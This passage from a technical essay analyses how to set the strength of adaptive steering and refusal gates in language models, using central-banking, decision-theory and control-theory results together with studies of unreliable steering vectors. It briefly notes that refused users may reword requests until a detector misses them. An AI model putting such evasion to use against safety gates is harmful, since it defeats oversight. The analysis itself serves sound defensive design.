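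The last row of the table affects how to interpret a comparison with a matched control. The matched control uses the reading from some other request, so its loss is Vx + k²(Vx + Vn). Any gate of this form with a positive gain has a lower loss, however noisy its signal. With Vn = 1, the raw gate has a loss of 1.0, compared with 1.5 for its matched control and 0.25 for fixed steering. So when the strength is set once per request, beating a matched control is evidence that the signal carries information, but the gain may still be far too high. Comparing the gate with a fixed strength that is off by 1, which has a loss of 1.25, would also hide this problem.

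Real signals are rarely in units of steering strength, and their errors may depend on the request. The result still holds if k* is replaced by the slope of the line that best predicts the required strength from the signal. *AdaSteer* fitted a line of this kind. A linear gate beats the best fixed strength if its gain is between zero and twice that slope.

Varying the gain can therefore show why a gate fails. As the gain rises from zero, the loss should fall, reach its lowest point at the fitted slope, return to the fixed-steering level at twice that slope, and then keep rising. If a gate does worse than fixed steering because its gain is too high, lowering the gain should fix it. If no gain helps, the signal has no linear relationship with the required strength. Obule's uncertainty-scaled steering could have failed for either reason, though Obule's explanation suggests the signal was uninformative.

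### A precedent from central banking

Economists have discussed the same problem since at least the 1940s. A central bank tends to raise interest rates when the economy produces more than it can sustain and lower them when it produces less. The difference between actual and sustainable production is the *output gap*. Nobody can observe it directly, and statisticians often revise their estimates of it years later.

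Orphanides (1998), in *Monetary Policy Evaluation With Noisy Information*, compared the output figures that Federal Reserve staff had from 1980 to 1992 with the revised figures available at the end of 1994. Output averaged 4.0% below its sustainable level in the original figures, but only 1.6% below in the revised ones. About 91% of the error in one half-year carried over into the next.

Orphanides then fitted a simple model of the American economy to these years and computed the best interest-rate rule. With exact data, the bank should raise the real interest rate by 2.61 percentage points for each point of the output gap. But when he simulated that rule with realistic noise, inflation and output were less stable than they had been in reality. If a rule must respond directly to the latest figures, and the bank cares equally about stabilizing inflation and output, the best coefficient on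 the gap falls to 1.05. If the noise were twice as large, it would fall to 0.20. Rules of this kind could hardly have improved on what actually happened.

The shrinkage formula accounts for only part of this drop. A coefficient of 1.05 is 40% of 2.61, which under the formula implies a noise variance about 1.5 times that of the gap. Doubling the size of the noise quadruples its variance, so the formula would give a coefficient of about 0.38, nearly twice Orphanides's figure. A likely reason is that errors in the gap last for years and each mistaken interest rate then disturbs the economy, whereas the formula covers a single decision that doesn't affect later ones. If so, the formula may suggest too high a gain for a gate that acts repeatedly within an answer while its errors persist from token to token.

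Orphanides later drew stronger conclusions. *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation* (2000) applies the Taylor rule, a formula that responds to inflation and the output gap, to the data policymakers had in the 1970s. The rule would have led to a policy much like the one that accompanied that decade's high inflation. *The quest for prosperity without inflation* (2000) extends the exercise to data from 1965 to 1993 and rejects the view that such activist rules can stabilize output without causing inflation. Svensson and Woodford took Orphanides to be arguing that a central bank should disregard uncertain gap data and respond only to inflation.

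Svensson and Woodford replied in *Indicator Variables for Optimal Policy* (2003) with a model of a bank that observes inflation exactly and sustainable output with error. In the model, the bank should respond to its best estimate of the gap as strongly as it would to the true gap. Noise affects only how the bank computes that estimate. As the measure of sustainable output gets noisier, its weight in the estimate falls towards zero, and the bank comes to infer the gap from inflation alone. The bank can therefore ignore a very noisy measure and still respond fully to its best estimate.

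Orphanides had made much the same point in 1998. A bank that first filters its data should respond to the filtered estimate with the full coefficient of 2.61. The lower coefficients apply to simple rules that filter and respond in one step, and these rules perform somewhat worse. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether a bank can compute the best estimate. Svensson and Woodford assume that it knows the structure of the economy and the size of the noise. Orphanides preferred simple rules partly because optimal policies may perform poorly when the model is wrong.

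Whether a gate's signal needs shrinking depends on whether it is already a best estimate or a raw measurement. A probe trained to predict the required strength by minimizing squared error gives approximately a best estimate for requests like those in its training data. Its output already includes the shrinkage, so shrinking it again would make the gate too cautious. A projection on a refusal direction, or a model's own unadjusted confidence, is a raw measurement. Kumaran and colleagues divided GPT-4o's raw scores by 4.1. If a gate's signal needed an equally large correction, the best gain would be about a quarter of the raw one, and using the signal uncorrected could be worse than ignoring it.

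Svensson and Woodford also faced a circular measurement. Inflation depends on what people expect the bank to do, which depends on the bank's estimate of the economy, which depends on inflation. They subtract from each measurement the part that comes from the estimate itself, then filter the rest. Subtracting the shift that steering causes in a probe's reading follows the same logic, though in their model the amount to subtract is known exactly.

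### Can free information hurt?

The advice to ignore a noisy signal seems to conflict with a well-known theorem. According to Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024), the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a coherent decision-maker always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Frank Ramsey had made the argument in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson had anticipated it in a 1931 paper. In the early 1950s, David Blackwell proved a related result, that no decision-maker can do better with a noisier version of a signal than with the original, whatever the losses.

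The core of Good's argument is short. Suppose that without a signal, the best strength is a₀. After seeing a reading, the decision-maker can choose the strength with the lowest expected loss given that reading. Since a₀ is still available, the new choice is at least as good as a₀ for every reading, and so it is at least as good on average:

average over s of [min over a of E(L | s)] ≤ min over a of E(L)

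Here s is the reading, a is the strength and L is the loss. The shrinkage formula is an example, since VxVn/(Vx + Vn) is below Vx for any finite noise. Using the signal lowers the loss by 0.05 when Vn = 1 and by 0.20 when Vn = 0.0625. Noise alone is therefore a reason to give a signal less weight, but never to discard it. The raw gate, whose loss is 1.0, doesn't contradict the theorem, because it doesn't choose the best strength for each reading.

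The theorem describes an ideal decision-maker, however, and a real gate can fall short of the ideal in several ways.

**Unknown noise.** Suppose the noise variance is 1, but the developers tested their signal on easy examples and believe the variance is 0.0625. They will choose a gain of 0.8, and the gate will lose 0.65, which is 2.6 times as much as fixed steering. If they make the opposite mistake, they will choose a gain of 0.2 for an accurate signal, and the gate will lose about 0.16, which is still less than the 0.25 that fixed steering loses. Overestimating the noise moves a gate towards fixed steering but never makes it worse than fixed steering, whereas underestimating the noise can push the gain past 2k*, where the gate is worse. Developers who are unsure how noisy their signal is should therefore prefer a low gain.

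The gate shrinks its readings towards the average required strength in the test data, which may differ from the average among real users. If the two averages differ by d, the gate's expected loss rises by (1 − k)²d², where k is the gain. If instead the signal has a constant bias of e, the loss rises by k²e². A lower gain therefore reduces the loss from a biased signal but increases the loss from a wrong average.

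Good's theorem also assumes that the decision-maker can assign a single probability to every possibility. Developers may know only that between 0.1% and 5% of requests will be harmful. In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele show that the theorem does not hold for such imprecise probabilities, given the plausible existing theories of how to act on them. They acknowledge that their analysis relies on an approach to sequences of decisions that could be controversial.

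**The wrong model.** A controller can be optimal for its model and still fail when the model is slightly off. Bernhardsson and Åström describe a textbook design for an aircraft in turbulence that becomes unstable if the strength of the aircraft's response changes by 5%. Hansen and Sargent study a decision-maker who distrusts the model and prepares for an imaginary opponent who distorts the shocks to do as much damage as possible, subject to a penalty for larger distortions. A modified form of certainty equivalence still holds, in that the decision-maker responds to forecasts in the same way, but the forecasts come from the distorted model. The distortion depends on how volatile the shocks are, so noise affects the final rule. A gate designed on this principle would keep its rule for turning estimates into intervention strengths and feed it deliberately pessimistic estimates.

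One linear probe adds almost no compute to running a model, but a signal that requires several extra answers can multiply the compute needed. If errors are independent, averaging 16 readings reduces the noise variance from 1 to 0.0625 and raises the value of the signal from 0.05 to 0.20. Averaging is worthwhile only if the compute for the 15 extra readings is worth less than 0.15 in total, in the same units.

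**Signals that change with use.** Good's argument assumes that observing the evidence does not change the facts. A gate's behaviour can change the facts, because users who are refused may reword their requests until the signal no longer detects them. Svensson and Woodford (2001), in *Indicator Variables for Optimal Policy under Asymmetric Information*, analysed a similar problem, in which the public knows things about the economy that the central bank does not. The bank should still respond to its best estimate as if it were exact, but it can no longer compute that estimate separately from its choice of policy. Users also have private information about how they intend to use an answer, so what a given wording reveals about intent may depend on the gate's rule. An intervention can also affect how much later readings reveal, which control theorists call the dual effect.

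### When one mistake costs more than the other

Squared error penalizes a steering strength that is 1 too low as much as one that is 1 too high. In safety interventions, these errors are rarely equally bad. If a request could help someone make a weapon, steering too weakly is much worse than steering too strongly. For an ordinary factual question, steering too strongly may be worse because it can cause a needless refusal.

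Suppose the loss is 9 for each unit of strength below the required level and 1 for each unit above it. The mean is then no longer the best choice. Raising the strength slightly reduces the loss by 9 per unit if the strength was too low and increases it by 1 per unit if it was too high, so the expected loss keeps falling until the chance that the strength is too low drops to 10%. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, this point is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. The table applies this rule to the earlier example, where the average required strength is 4 and the variance is 0.25.

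| Policy | Average strength | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed steering at the mean | 4.00 | 1.99 |
| Fixed steering with a margin | 4.64 | 0.88 |
| Gate using the best estimate, Vn = 1 | 4.00 | 1.78 |
| Gate with a margin, Vn = 1 | 4.57 | 0.78 |
| Gate using the best estimate, Vn = 0.0625 | 4.00 | 0.89 |
| Gate with a margin, Vn = 0.0625 | 4.29 | 0.39 |

Certainty equivalence fails here because the right steering strength depends on both the estimate and its uncertainty. Even with the accurate signal, a gate that acts on its best estimate has a slightly higher loss than fixed steering with a well-chosen margin. An experimenter who compared only those two policies might conclude that the signal was useless, even though adding a margin to the gate would more than halve its loss. Free information still helps when the designer uses it properly, since the gate with a margin beats fixed steering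 with a margin at both noise levels. A better signal also allows a smaller margin, which reduces needless refusals.

Leaving out the margin matters more as one mistake becomes worse relative to the other. When one is 9 times as bad, acting on the best estimate produces about 2.3 times the expected loss of using the best margin, and when it is 99 times as bad, about 15 times. If needless refusals are the worse mistake, the margin has the same size but the opposite sign, and the gate should steer less than its best estimate suggests.

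The quadratic premise can also fail for reasons other than unequal losses. *Certainty equivalence* gives an example in which the loss is the distance between an action and an unknown number, and the only actions are −1 and +1, much as an on/off gate has only two settings. In one version, the number is −1 in 99 cases out of 100 and 99 in the remaining case. Its mean is 0, so the two actions look equally good if only the mean is considered, but the average loss is 1 for choosing −1 and 2.96 for choosing +1. The notes prove that when loss is a distance, acting on the mean gives an expected loss of at most three times the minimum, and this example comes close to that limit. A rare, extreme request could distort an on/off gate in the same way if the gate's designer averaged severities before deciding whether to intervene. Comparing the expected loss from intervening with that from doing nothing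 avoids the problem and leads to a threshold that depends on the losses.

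## Caution when the intervention's effect is uncertain

A developer may know exactly how much steering a request needs but not what the steering will do. Suppose the lock-picking request needs a strength of 4 if the model responds to the steering vector as usual. With this particular wording, the model might respond twice as strongly, hardly respond at all, or become more willing to help, and a more accurate harm probe wouldn't help the developer predict which. Shrinkage corrects for errors in estimating how much steering a request needs, but uncertainty about the effect requires a separate correction.

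### Brainard's rule

Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, derived this correction for economic policy, and Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, gives a simple version. Let x be the change in behaviour that a request needs and u the steering strength. Each unit of strength changes behaviour by b, which varies from request to request with mean m and variance Vb. The remaining error is x − bu, and its expected square is

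E[(x − bu)²] = (x − mu)² + u²Vb

The first term is the loss from missing the target on average. The second is the unpredictability that steering itself adds, which grows with the square of the strength. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives the best strength:

u = m·x / (m² + Vb)

With no uncertainty, this is x/m, the full correction. The table shows the effect of increasing uncertainty when m = 1. Without steering, the loss is x².

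| Standard deviation of the effect | Best strength | Loss at the best strength | Loss at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.8x | 0.20x² | 0.25x² |
| 1 | 0.5x | 0.50x² | 1.00x² |
| 2 | 0.2x | 0.80x² | 4.00x² |

When the standard deviation of the effect is as large as its mean, steering at full strength is on average no better than doing nothing. Uncertainty that doesn't depend on the steering strength, such as the random draw of the next token, doesn't change the best strength, as under certainty equivalence. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999) quotes the central banker Alan Blinder's practical advice to work out the right response while ignoring uncertainty "and then do less".

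A gate may need both shrinkage, which pulls the strength towards its average, and Brainard's rule, which pulls it towards zero. In the earlier example, the average required strength was 4, and a reading of 5 from the more accurate signal gave an estimate of 4.8. If the effect has a standard deviation of 0.5, the gate should use 0.8 × 4.8, or about 3.8. Fixed steering needs the same correction, which lowers its strength from 4 to 3.2.

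Brainard's rule therefore makes gating less valuable, though it doesn't in itself favour fixed steering over gating. If the effect varies independently of the signal and the need, the advantage of the best gate over the best fixed strength is multiplied by m²/(m² + Vb). The accurate signal reduces the loss by 0.20 when the effect is certain, by 0.16 when the effect's standard deviation is 0.5, and by 0.10 when it is 1.

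### Requests on which steering backfires

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how much the effect of steering varies. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions, each testing one behaviour or attitude, and compared the model's raw scores for the two answers with and without steering. On average, steering moved the scores in the intended direction, but it moved them the other way on about a third of questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across the sets. Tan and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2024. Any movement in the wrong direction counts as a reversal, so some reversals may be too small to change an answer.

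To see what such reversals imply for Brainard's rule, suppose every request responds to a unit of steering by exactly one unit, but some in the wrong direction. The last column describes a gate that recognises those requests perfectly, leaves them unsteered and steers the others at strength x.

| Share reversed | Mean effect | Strength based on the mean alone | Strength from Brainard's rule | Loss removed by Brainard's rule | Loss removed by skipping reversed requests |
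|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.94 | 1.06x | 0.94x | 88% | 97% |
| One third | 0.33 | 3x | 0.33x | 11% | 67% |
| 50% | 0 | None | 0 | 0% | 50% |

If steering has the opposite of its intended effect on a third of requests, a developer who looked only at the weak average effect would triple the strength to compensate, making the loss eight times what it would be without steering. Brainard's rule avoids this but removes only a ninth of the unsteered loss. Skipping the requests that respond in reverse removes two thirds of it. A signal that predicts how a request will respond to steering could therefore be very valuable, even if it contains no information about how much steering the request needs.

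Braun and colleagues found two predictors of how well steering works for a behaviour as a whole. Steering worked better when the differences between paired training activations pointed in similar directions, and when activations with and without the behaviour were well separated along the steering vector. Developers can use these measures to decide which vectors to avoid, but they would need something else to decide which individual requests not to steer.

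Collecting more training examples probably wouldn't solve the problem. With 200 to 500 examples, vectors computed from different random samples were almost identical, with cosine similarities above 0.99, so most of the variation comes from how a given vector affects different questions. Changing the format of the training prompts didn't help much either. Seven formats produced vectors that often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but they performed about equally well. Braun (2026) concludes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that a single direction is often too simple to approximate how the model represents a behaviour.

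Becker, Chu and Lao (2026), in *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, steered ten behaviours at a fixed strength of about 3.9, compared with 1 in most of Braun and colleagues' experiments. Each behaviour's own vector moved only 35% to 54% of prompts in the intended direction. They also adapted the strength to each prompt by drawing five candidate strengths from a distribution that depended on the similarity between the prompt's concept and the steering vector, then measuring the effect of each to find the best. This raised the average share of prompts moved in the intended direction from 46% to 57% across the ten behaviours.

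Part of that improvement may come from trying several strengths, which would help even if the similarity signal were useless. When Becker and colleagues replaced the similarity with a constant, peak accuracy across behaviours fell from 73.3% to 67.2%, which suggests that the signal contributed about six points. Those peaks come from choosing the best of several vectors for each behaviour. For at least nine of the ten behaviours, another behaviour's vector did better than its own, so a vector's label appears to be a poor guide to its effect. Steering still failed on about a quarter of prompts. A strength of 8 steered almost all of them, but often made the text incoherent or irrelevant.

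Adapting the steering strength can also improve average performance without preventing harm in individual cases. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that steers each token as strongly as possible while keeping the activation within the normal range for text that shows the desired behaviour. The paper compares this method with steering at a fixed strength of 1.5 on six models and seven tasks, using a score that is negative when steering makes performance worse. The adaptive method had a higher average score on every model, but it made performance worse in 7 of the 42 combinations of model and task, compared with 6 for fixed steering. For Qwen-2.5-7B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it scored −0.49, compared with 0.04 for fixed steering. Keeping activations within the normal range protects the text's coherence, but steering within that range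 can still have the wrong effect.

### The dose-response curve

Brainard's rule assumes that doubling the strength doubles the effect. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out the actual shape of the curve for a simplified language model, in which each concept is a separate group of tokens and the model has learned its training data perfectly. They derived three results:

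- The probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off.
- The probability of most individual tokens rises to a peak and then falls. Tokens unrelated to the target peak at lower strengths than tokens related to it.
- The model's error in predicting ordinary text grows with the square of the strength near zero. In a real transformer it later levels off, because very strong steering makes the output independent of the prompt.

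They then tested these predictions on eleven models and twelve concepts, including joy, evil and sycophancy but not refusal or abstention. The curve for prediction error on a million tokens of web text had the expected shape in every model. The curves for how common each concept became were mostly S-shaped, but in some cases strong steering produced strings of punctuation and the concept became less common again.

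This curvature makes fluctuations in strength costly even when the average strength is right. If B(u) is the net benefit of strength u, and u varies around its mean ū with variance Vu, then approximately

average of B(u) = B(ū) + ½·B″(ū)·Vu

Here B″ is the second derivative, which is negative where the curve bends downwards. Suppose an intervention of strength u produces the desired behaviour with probability 1/(1 + e^(4 − u)) and reduces text quality by 0.01u². The best constant strength is then about 6.

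| | Always 6 | Half the time 4, half the time 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the desired behaviour | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Cost in text quality | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Net benefit | 0.52 | 0.34 |

Both policies have an average strength of 6, but fluctuation lowers the net benefit by 0.18, close to the 0.20 that the formula gives. At the bottom of the S-curve, fluctuation raises the net benefit. A constant strength of 2 has a net benefit of 0.08, while alternating between 0 and 4 gives 0.18, because a strength of 2 is too weak to do much. Developers who can use only a little steering on average may therefore do better to apply it strongly some of the time and not at all otherwise, even if the timing is random.

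A gate's strength also fluctuates, so the gate has to gain enough from matching strength to need to make up for this cost. With squared error, a gate does better than fixed steering at the same average strength only if

2 × (covariance of the gate's strength with the required strength) > variance of the gate's strength

The earlier limit on a linear gate's gain is a special case of this condition, which also holds for on/off gates.

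Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that the peak for each token depends on the prompt. This is a reason to adapt the strength to the prompt, but they leave designing a rule for this to future work. For now, they suggest finding the strength at which the text begins to degenerate, then choosing the strength below it that produces the most of the desired concept with an acceptable loss of quality.

### When uncertain corrections repeat

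Brainard's rule covers a single correction. When a controller acts repeatedly, the unpredictability that each action adds carries over into the next step. Athans, Ku and Gershwin (1977), in *The uncertainty threshold principle*, showed that beyond a certain level of uncertainty, no optimal policy exists for an unlimited period, because even the lowest achievable cost is infinite. In their model, a controller tries to keep a number z near zero:

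next z = f·z + b·u + noise

Here f is the factor by which a deviation grows or fades by itself, and b is the effect of the action. Both vary randomly, with a fresh draw at each step. Let F and m be their means, Vf and Vb their variances, and C their covariance. Ku, Athans and Varaiya (1977), in *The Effects of Discounted Cost on the Uncertainty Threshold Principle*, restate the condition for a solution as

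M = Vf + F² − (C + F·m)² / (Vb + m²) < 1

M is the smallest factor by which any linear rule can multiply the expected square of z in one step, leaving aside the added noise. If f is known exactly, M reduces to F²·Vb/(m² + Vb), which is the squared growth factor times the share of the loss that remains under Brainard's rule. Suppose deviations grow by 20% per step and m is 1. If b has a standard deviation of 1, M is 0.72 and the controller can keep the expected square bounded. If the standard deviation is 2, M is 1.15 and the expected square grows whatever the controller does. If deviations fade by themselves, uncertainty about b alone cannot raise M above 1.

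This principle applies only loosely to language models. A gate that sets its strength once per request makes no repeated corrections. Even a gate that acts at every token takes a finite number of steps, and Ku and colleagues show that a best policy always exists in that case. The effects of steering are also bounded, since the model's output approaches a fixed limit under very strong steering. Finally, the principle assumes that each step's effect is independent of the last, but a vector that backfires at one token may well backfire at the next.

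A short answer reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because above the threshold the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of steps. In *Parameter-Sensitivity Study for a Linear-Quadratic Control Problem with Random State Coefficients*, Tesfatsion (1978) simulated ten-step problems in which deviations doubled on average at each step and the effect of the action was known exactly. When the standard deviation of the growth factor rose from 1.0 (the threshold) to 1.5, the average total cost over 50 runs rose from about 44 to 8,202.

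The costs in these simulations were also highly skewed, so an average can hide how often serious failures occur. *Control Capacity* (Ranade and Sahai, 2017) shows that how much uncertainty a controller can tolerate depends on which statistical moment it has to keep stable. The original threshold applies to the mean square, which heavily weights rare, extreme errors.

Putting less weight on later steps can hide the problem too. If each step counts 90% as much as the one before, an optimal policy exists for M up to 1.11, but when M is between 1 and 1.11, the mean square still grows without limit under that policy. Similarly, a developer who evaluated mainly the openings of long answers could choose a gate that scores well even though the later text deteriorates.

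### When caution means steering harder

Brainard's rule could make the intervention too weak for the most dangerous requests. If a request for help with a weapon needs a strength of 8 and the effect's standard deviation equals its mean, the rule gives a strength of 4. But this result depends on squared error, which penalizes overshooting and undershooting equally. The table gives the best strength under other losses, assuming the effect is normally distributed with a mean of 1.

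| Loss | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.80x | 0.50x |
| Equal cost per unit in both directions | 0.81x | 0.55x |
| Shortfall 9 times as costly as excess | 1.46x | 1.00x |

When a shortfall is nine times as bad as an overshoot, the best steering strength is nearly 50% higher for a moderately uncertain effect than for a certain one. If the effect's standard deviation is 1, the best strength falls back to x, partly because about 16% of requests now respond in reverse, and steering them harder does more harm. The calculation leaves out the damage that excessive steering does to the text, which limits how strongly a developer can steer.

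Developers can also switch to an intervention whose effect is more certain. A stock refusal doesn't depend on how the model responds to a steering vector, so Vb is close to zero and there is no reason to hold back under Brainard's rule. There is still separate uncertainty about whether the detector is right. For severe requests, switching to a stock refusal is better than increasing the strength of an unreliable steering vector.

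The analysis so far assumes that developers know how the effect varies. If they know only its range, they can choose the strength with the smallest worst-case loss. Barlevy shows that when the effect is certain to be positive, this strength is x divided by the midpoint of the range. Suppose the usual effect is 1, but it could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.4. The midpoint is 0.8, so the best worst-case strength is 1.25x, compared with x if the effect were known to be 1. If the range were 0.6 to 1.8, the strength would be 0.83x. Worst-case reasoning can therefore favour either more or less steering, depending on whether the range extends further below or above the usual effect.

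If the effect could be negative, the worst-case answer is not to steer at all. This makes the method very sensitive to small changes in the range of possible effects. For effects from 0.01 to 1.59 it gives a strength of 1.25x, but for effects from −0.01 to 1.61 it gives zero. Barlevy criticises such jumps because they slightly improve the worst case but cause large losses in other cases. Since steering backfires on some requests for nearly every behaviour tested, a developer who applied this rule to each request would almost never steer.

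Uncertainty about how long a problem will last can also justify a stronger response. In another of Barlevy's examples, a policymaker tries to offset shocks without knowing what share of each one carries over to the next period. Suppose the share is between 0.3 and 0.9. The midpoint is 0.6, but the policy with the smallest worst-case loss offsets 0.71 of the previous shock, because errors do more harm when shocks persist. Minimizing average loss instead calls for an even larger offset, about 0.80 if 0.3 and 0.9 are equally likely. Similarly, if a harmful step early in an answer may make later steps harmful too, a gate should correct it more strongly than the average persistence of such errors would suggest.

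## Feedback and stability within one generation

A gate that reads the model at every token creates a feedback loop. Steering one token changes the activations and text that the next reading depends on, so one misreading can affect many later tokens. Shrinkage and Brainard's rule treat each correction separately, but in a feedback loop the best gain also depends on how long a correction lasts and how late the readings arrive.

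### A loop with a noisy reading

Let x be the distance between the model's behaviour and its target at one token. The gate reads x + n, where n is measurement noise, and pushes back in proportion:

x' = f·x − k(x + n) + e

Here x' is the deviation at the next token, f is the share of a deviation that carries over, and e is a random disturbance, such as the draw of the next token. The gain k is the change in the next deviation per unit of reading, so it combines the gate's own gain with the effect of steering. Suppose that n and e are independent from token to token, with variances Vn and Ve. If f − k lies between −1 and 1, the variance of x settles at

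V = (Ve + k²Vn) / (1 − (f − k)²)

The numerator is the randomness that enters at each token, including the noise the gate adds. The denominator reflects how quickly old deviations fade.

When f = 0.9 and Ve = 0.19, the variance without feedback is 1. Fixed steering leaves it at 1, because a constant push moves the average deviation but not the spread around it. A feedback gain of 0.4 cuts the variance to 0.47 when Vn = 1 but raises it to 1.11 when Vn = 4. The loop is equally stable in both cases, so a proof of stability doesn't show that a gate is better than fixed steering.

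Feedback lowers the variance when

0 < k < 2f·V₀ / (V₀ + Vn)

where V₀ is the variance without feedback. The limit is 0.9 at the lower noise level and 0.36 at the higher one. The quantity f·V₀/(V₀ + Vn) is also the correlation between successive readings in unsteered text, here 0.45 or 0.18. Developers can therefore estimate the limit without measuring the noise separately, by doubling that correlation. They still need to know how far steering moves the next reading.

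The best gains are 0.27 and 0.12, which give variances of 0.44 and 0.63. Applying the single-decision shrinkage formula to the unsteered variance gives gains of 0.45 and 0.18. These are too high because feedback keeps the true deviations small, so noise makes up more of each reading. Orphanides's interest-rate rule differed from the shrinkage formula in the same direction.

Persistent errors are harder to handle than independent noise. If the gate misclassifies the topic of a request, the error probably lasts for the whole answer. A constant error b shifts the deviation by −kb/(1 − f + k), which is −0.8b at a gain of 0.4. When such errors have a variance of 1 across answers, the mean squared deviation is 0.89, almost twice the 0.47 with independent noise of the same variance. Constant errors also make successive readings agree, so the correlation rule would allow too high a gain.

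### Averaging and delay

Averaging several readings can reduce noise, but the average still reflects old deviations after the behaviour has changed. The table gives the mean squared deviation for several rules. The averaging rule gives the newest reading a weight of 0.2 and reduces the weight of older readings by 20% per token, so its memory is about five tokens.

| Rule | Vn = 0 | Vn = 1 | Vn = 4 |
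|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gain 0.4, latest reading | 0.25 | 0.47 | 1.11 |
| Gain 0.4, five-token average | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| Gain 0.4, reading one token late | 0.39 | 0.71 | 1.68 |
| Best gain, latest reading | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

Averaging helps only when the noise is high, but even then, lowering the gain to 0.12 and using only the latest reading works much better (0.63 compared with 0.94). In this example, no rule that uses past readings can beat the best gain on the latest one. After the best correction, the expected deviation at the next token is zero whatever the earlier readings were, so they don't improve the next estimate. This holds only if the noise is independent, pushing carries no penalty, and the designer knows f and the variances.

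A pure delay is worse, because it adds lag without removing any noise. It also lowers the gain at which the loop becomes unstable, from 1.9 to 1. Gates based on next-token entropy can't easily avoid this delay. The model computes its next-token probabilities only after the last layer, which is too late to steer a middle layer for the same token. A gate that runs the model once per token therefore has to use the previous token's entropy.

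### How long a push lasts

The value of f for a language model depends partly on the *attention cache*. For each token the model processes, every layer stores two lists of numbers in this cache, called keys and values. The keys help determine how strongly later tokens attend to that token, and the values contain the information they take from it. Steering a token changes its keys and values in later layers, and the changed entries stay in the cache for the rest of the answer.

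In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) showed that a single change to the cache can alter what a model goes on to write. After the model had read the prompt, they added vectors that encouraged step-by-step reasoning to the stored keys and values of one token, then let the model answer without intervening again. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy rose from 74.3% to 79.3%, while ordinary activation steering left it at 74.2%. On the word problems of GSM8K, the cache edit lowered accuracy from 68.5% to 67.2%.

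Belitsky and colleagues argue that steering every token makes these effects accumulate into "oversteering". In the scalar loop with f = 0.9, for example, one push still has 35% of its effect ten tokens later, and a constant push builds up to ten times its initial effect. If developers choose a steering strength by looking at the first few tokens, it could be far too high for a long answer. Because the effects of earlier pushes persist, the model also doesn't return to normal immediately when the gate closes.

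In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered only the last token of the prompt, or that token and the next four. They tested four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on safety, sentiment, politeness and two rules for formatting the final answer to a mathematics problem. These short interventions often kept much of the effect of steering every token and damaged general ability less. The formatting changes appeared after the model had finished reasoning, long after steering had stopped.

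They also derived how much stronger steering must be when it is applied to fewer tokens. For one layer's attention, strongly steering a single token has roughly the same effect as weakly steering many if the strength is scaled up by the ratio of the many tokens' total attention to the single token's. If a later token attends equally to ten steered tokens, steering only one of them would take ten times the strength to have the same effect. On OLMo 3 7B, the predicted strength gave the closest match in attention output of those tested, but it need not be the best strength for behaviour.

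These experiments don't establish how the effect persists. The altered cache may keep influencing the model, or the model may be continuing the text it has already produced. In one of Zhu and Zhu's examples, steering the last prompt token made the model begin with "Sorry", and a refusal followed. A model that has written "Sorry" is likely to refuse even if its cache is restored. In either case, when the opening determines the rest of the answer, a gate that takes a reading at every later token can have little effect on the outcome.

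### When steering has a different effect from the one expected

A feedback loop's *gain margin* is the range of factors by which an action's real effect can differ from its modelled effect without making the loop unstable. If a controller can measure the state exactly, the optimal regulator for a linear system with quadratic costs stays stable at any factor above one half. By the separation principle, combining that regulator with a Kalman filter is optimal when measurements are noisy. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that this combination has no guaranteed gain margin.

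Doyle's proof is a counterexample in which two linked quantities grow on their own and the controller can measure only one of them. Whatever penalties and disturbances the designer assumes, the loop becomes unstable if the controller's action is 6.25% stronger than the model predicts. Penalizing errors more heavily and assuming larger disturbances shrink this margin towards zero. This happens because the filter infers the current state partly from the controller's past actions. If those actions had more effect than the model predicts, the estimate is wrong, and the controller bases its next action on it.

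Steering resembles this case when a gate corrects its readings for its own influence, for example by subtracting the shift expected from the steering vector. That correction relies on a model of steering, and if the model is wrong, the gate can register its own influence as a change in the request. Doyle's result means that a gate that is optimal on paper isn't guaranteed to be robust, so designers have to test each loop. They could run the same gate with the steering vector scaled to half, one and a half times and twice its usual length, and check that behaviour changes smoothly.

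A simpler loop can be much more tolerant of steering that is stronger than expected. The scalar gate with a gain of 0.4, which uses only the latest reading, stays stable until steering is 4.75 times the expected strength. Performance suffers sooner, with the variance at Vn = 1 rising from 0.47 to 0.84 when steering is twice as strong as expected.

A reversed effect, which Braun and colleagues found on about a third of questions, is more dangerous than an excessive one. In the scalar loop, a full reversal makes the deviation grow by 30% per token, and a reversed effect a quarter of the usual size is enough to make the loop unstable. As the deviation grows, the gate applies more of the steering that causes it. Real gates have a maximum strength, so they would probably end up steering at that maximum on the requests that should receive no steering. Fixed steering also does harm on these requests,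 but it doesn't escalate. A gate could therefore do better than fixed steering on average but worse on these requests, which experimenters could check by reporting them separately.

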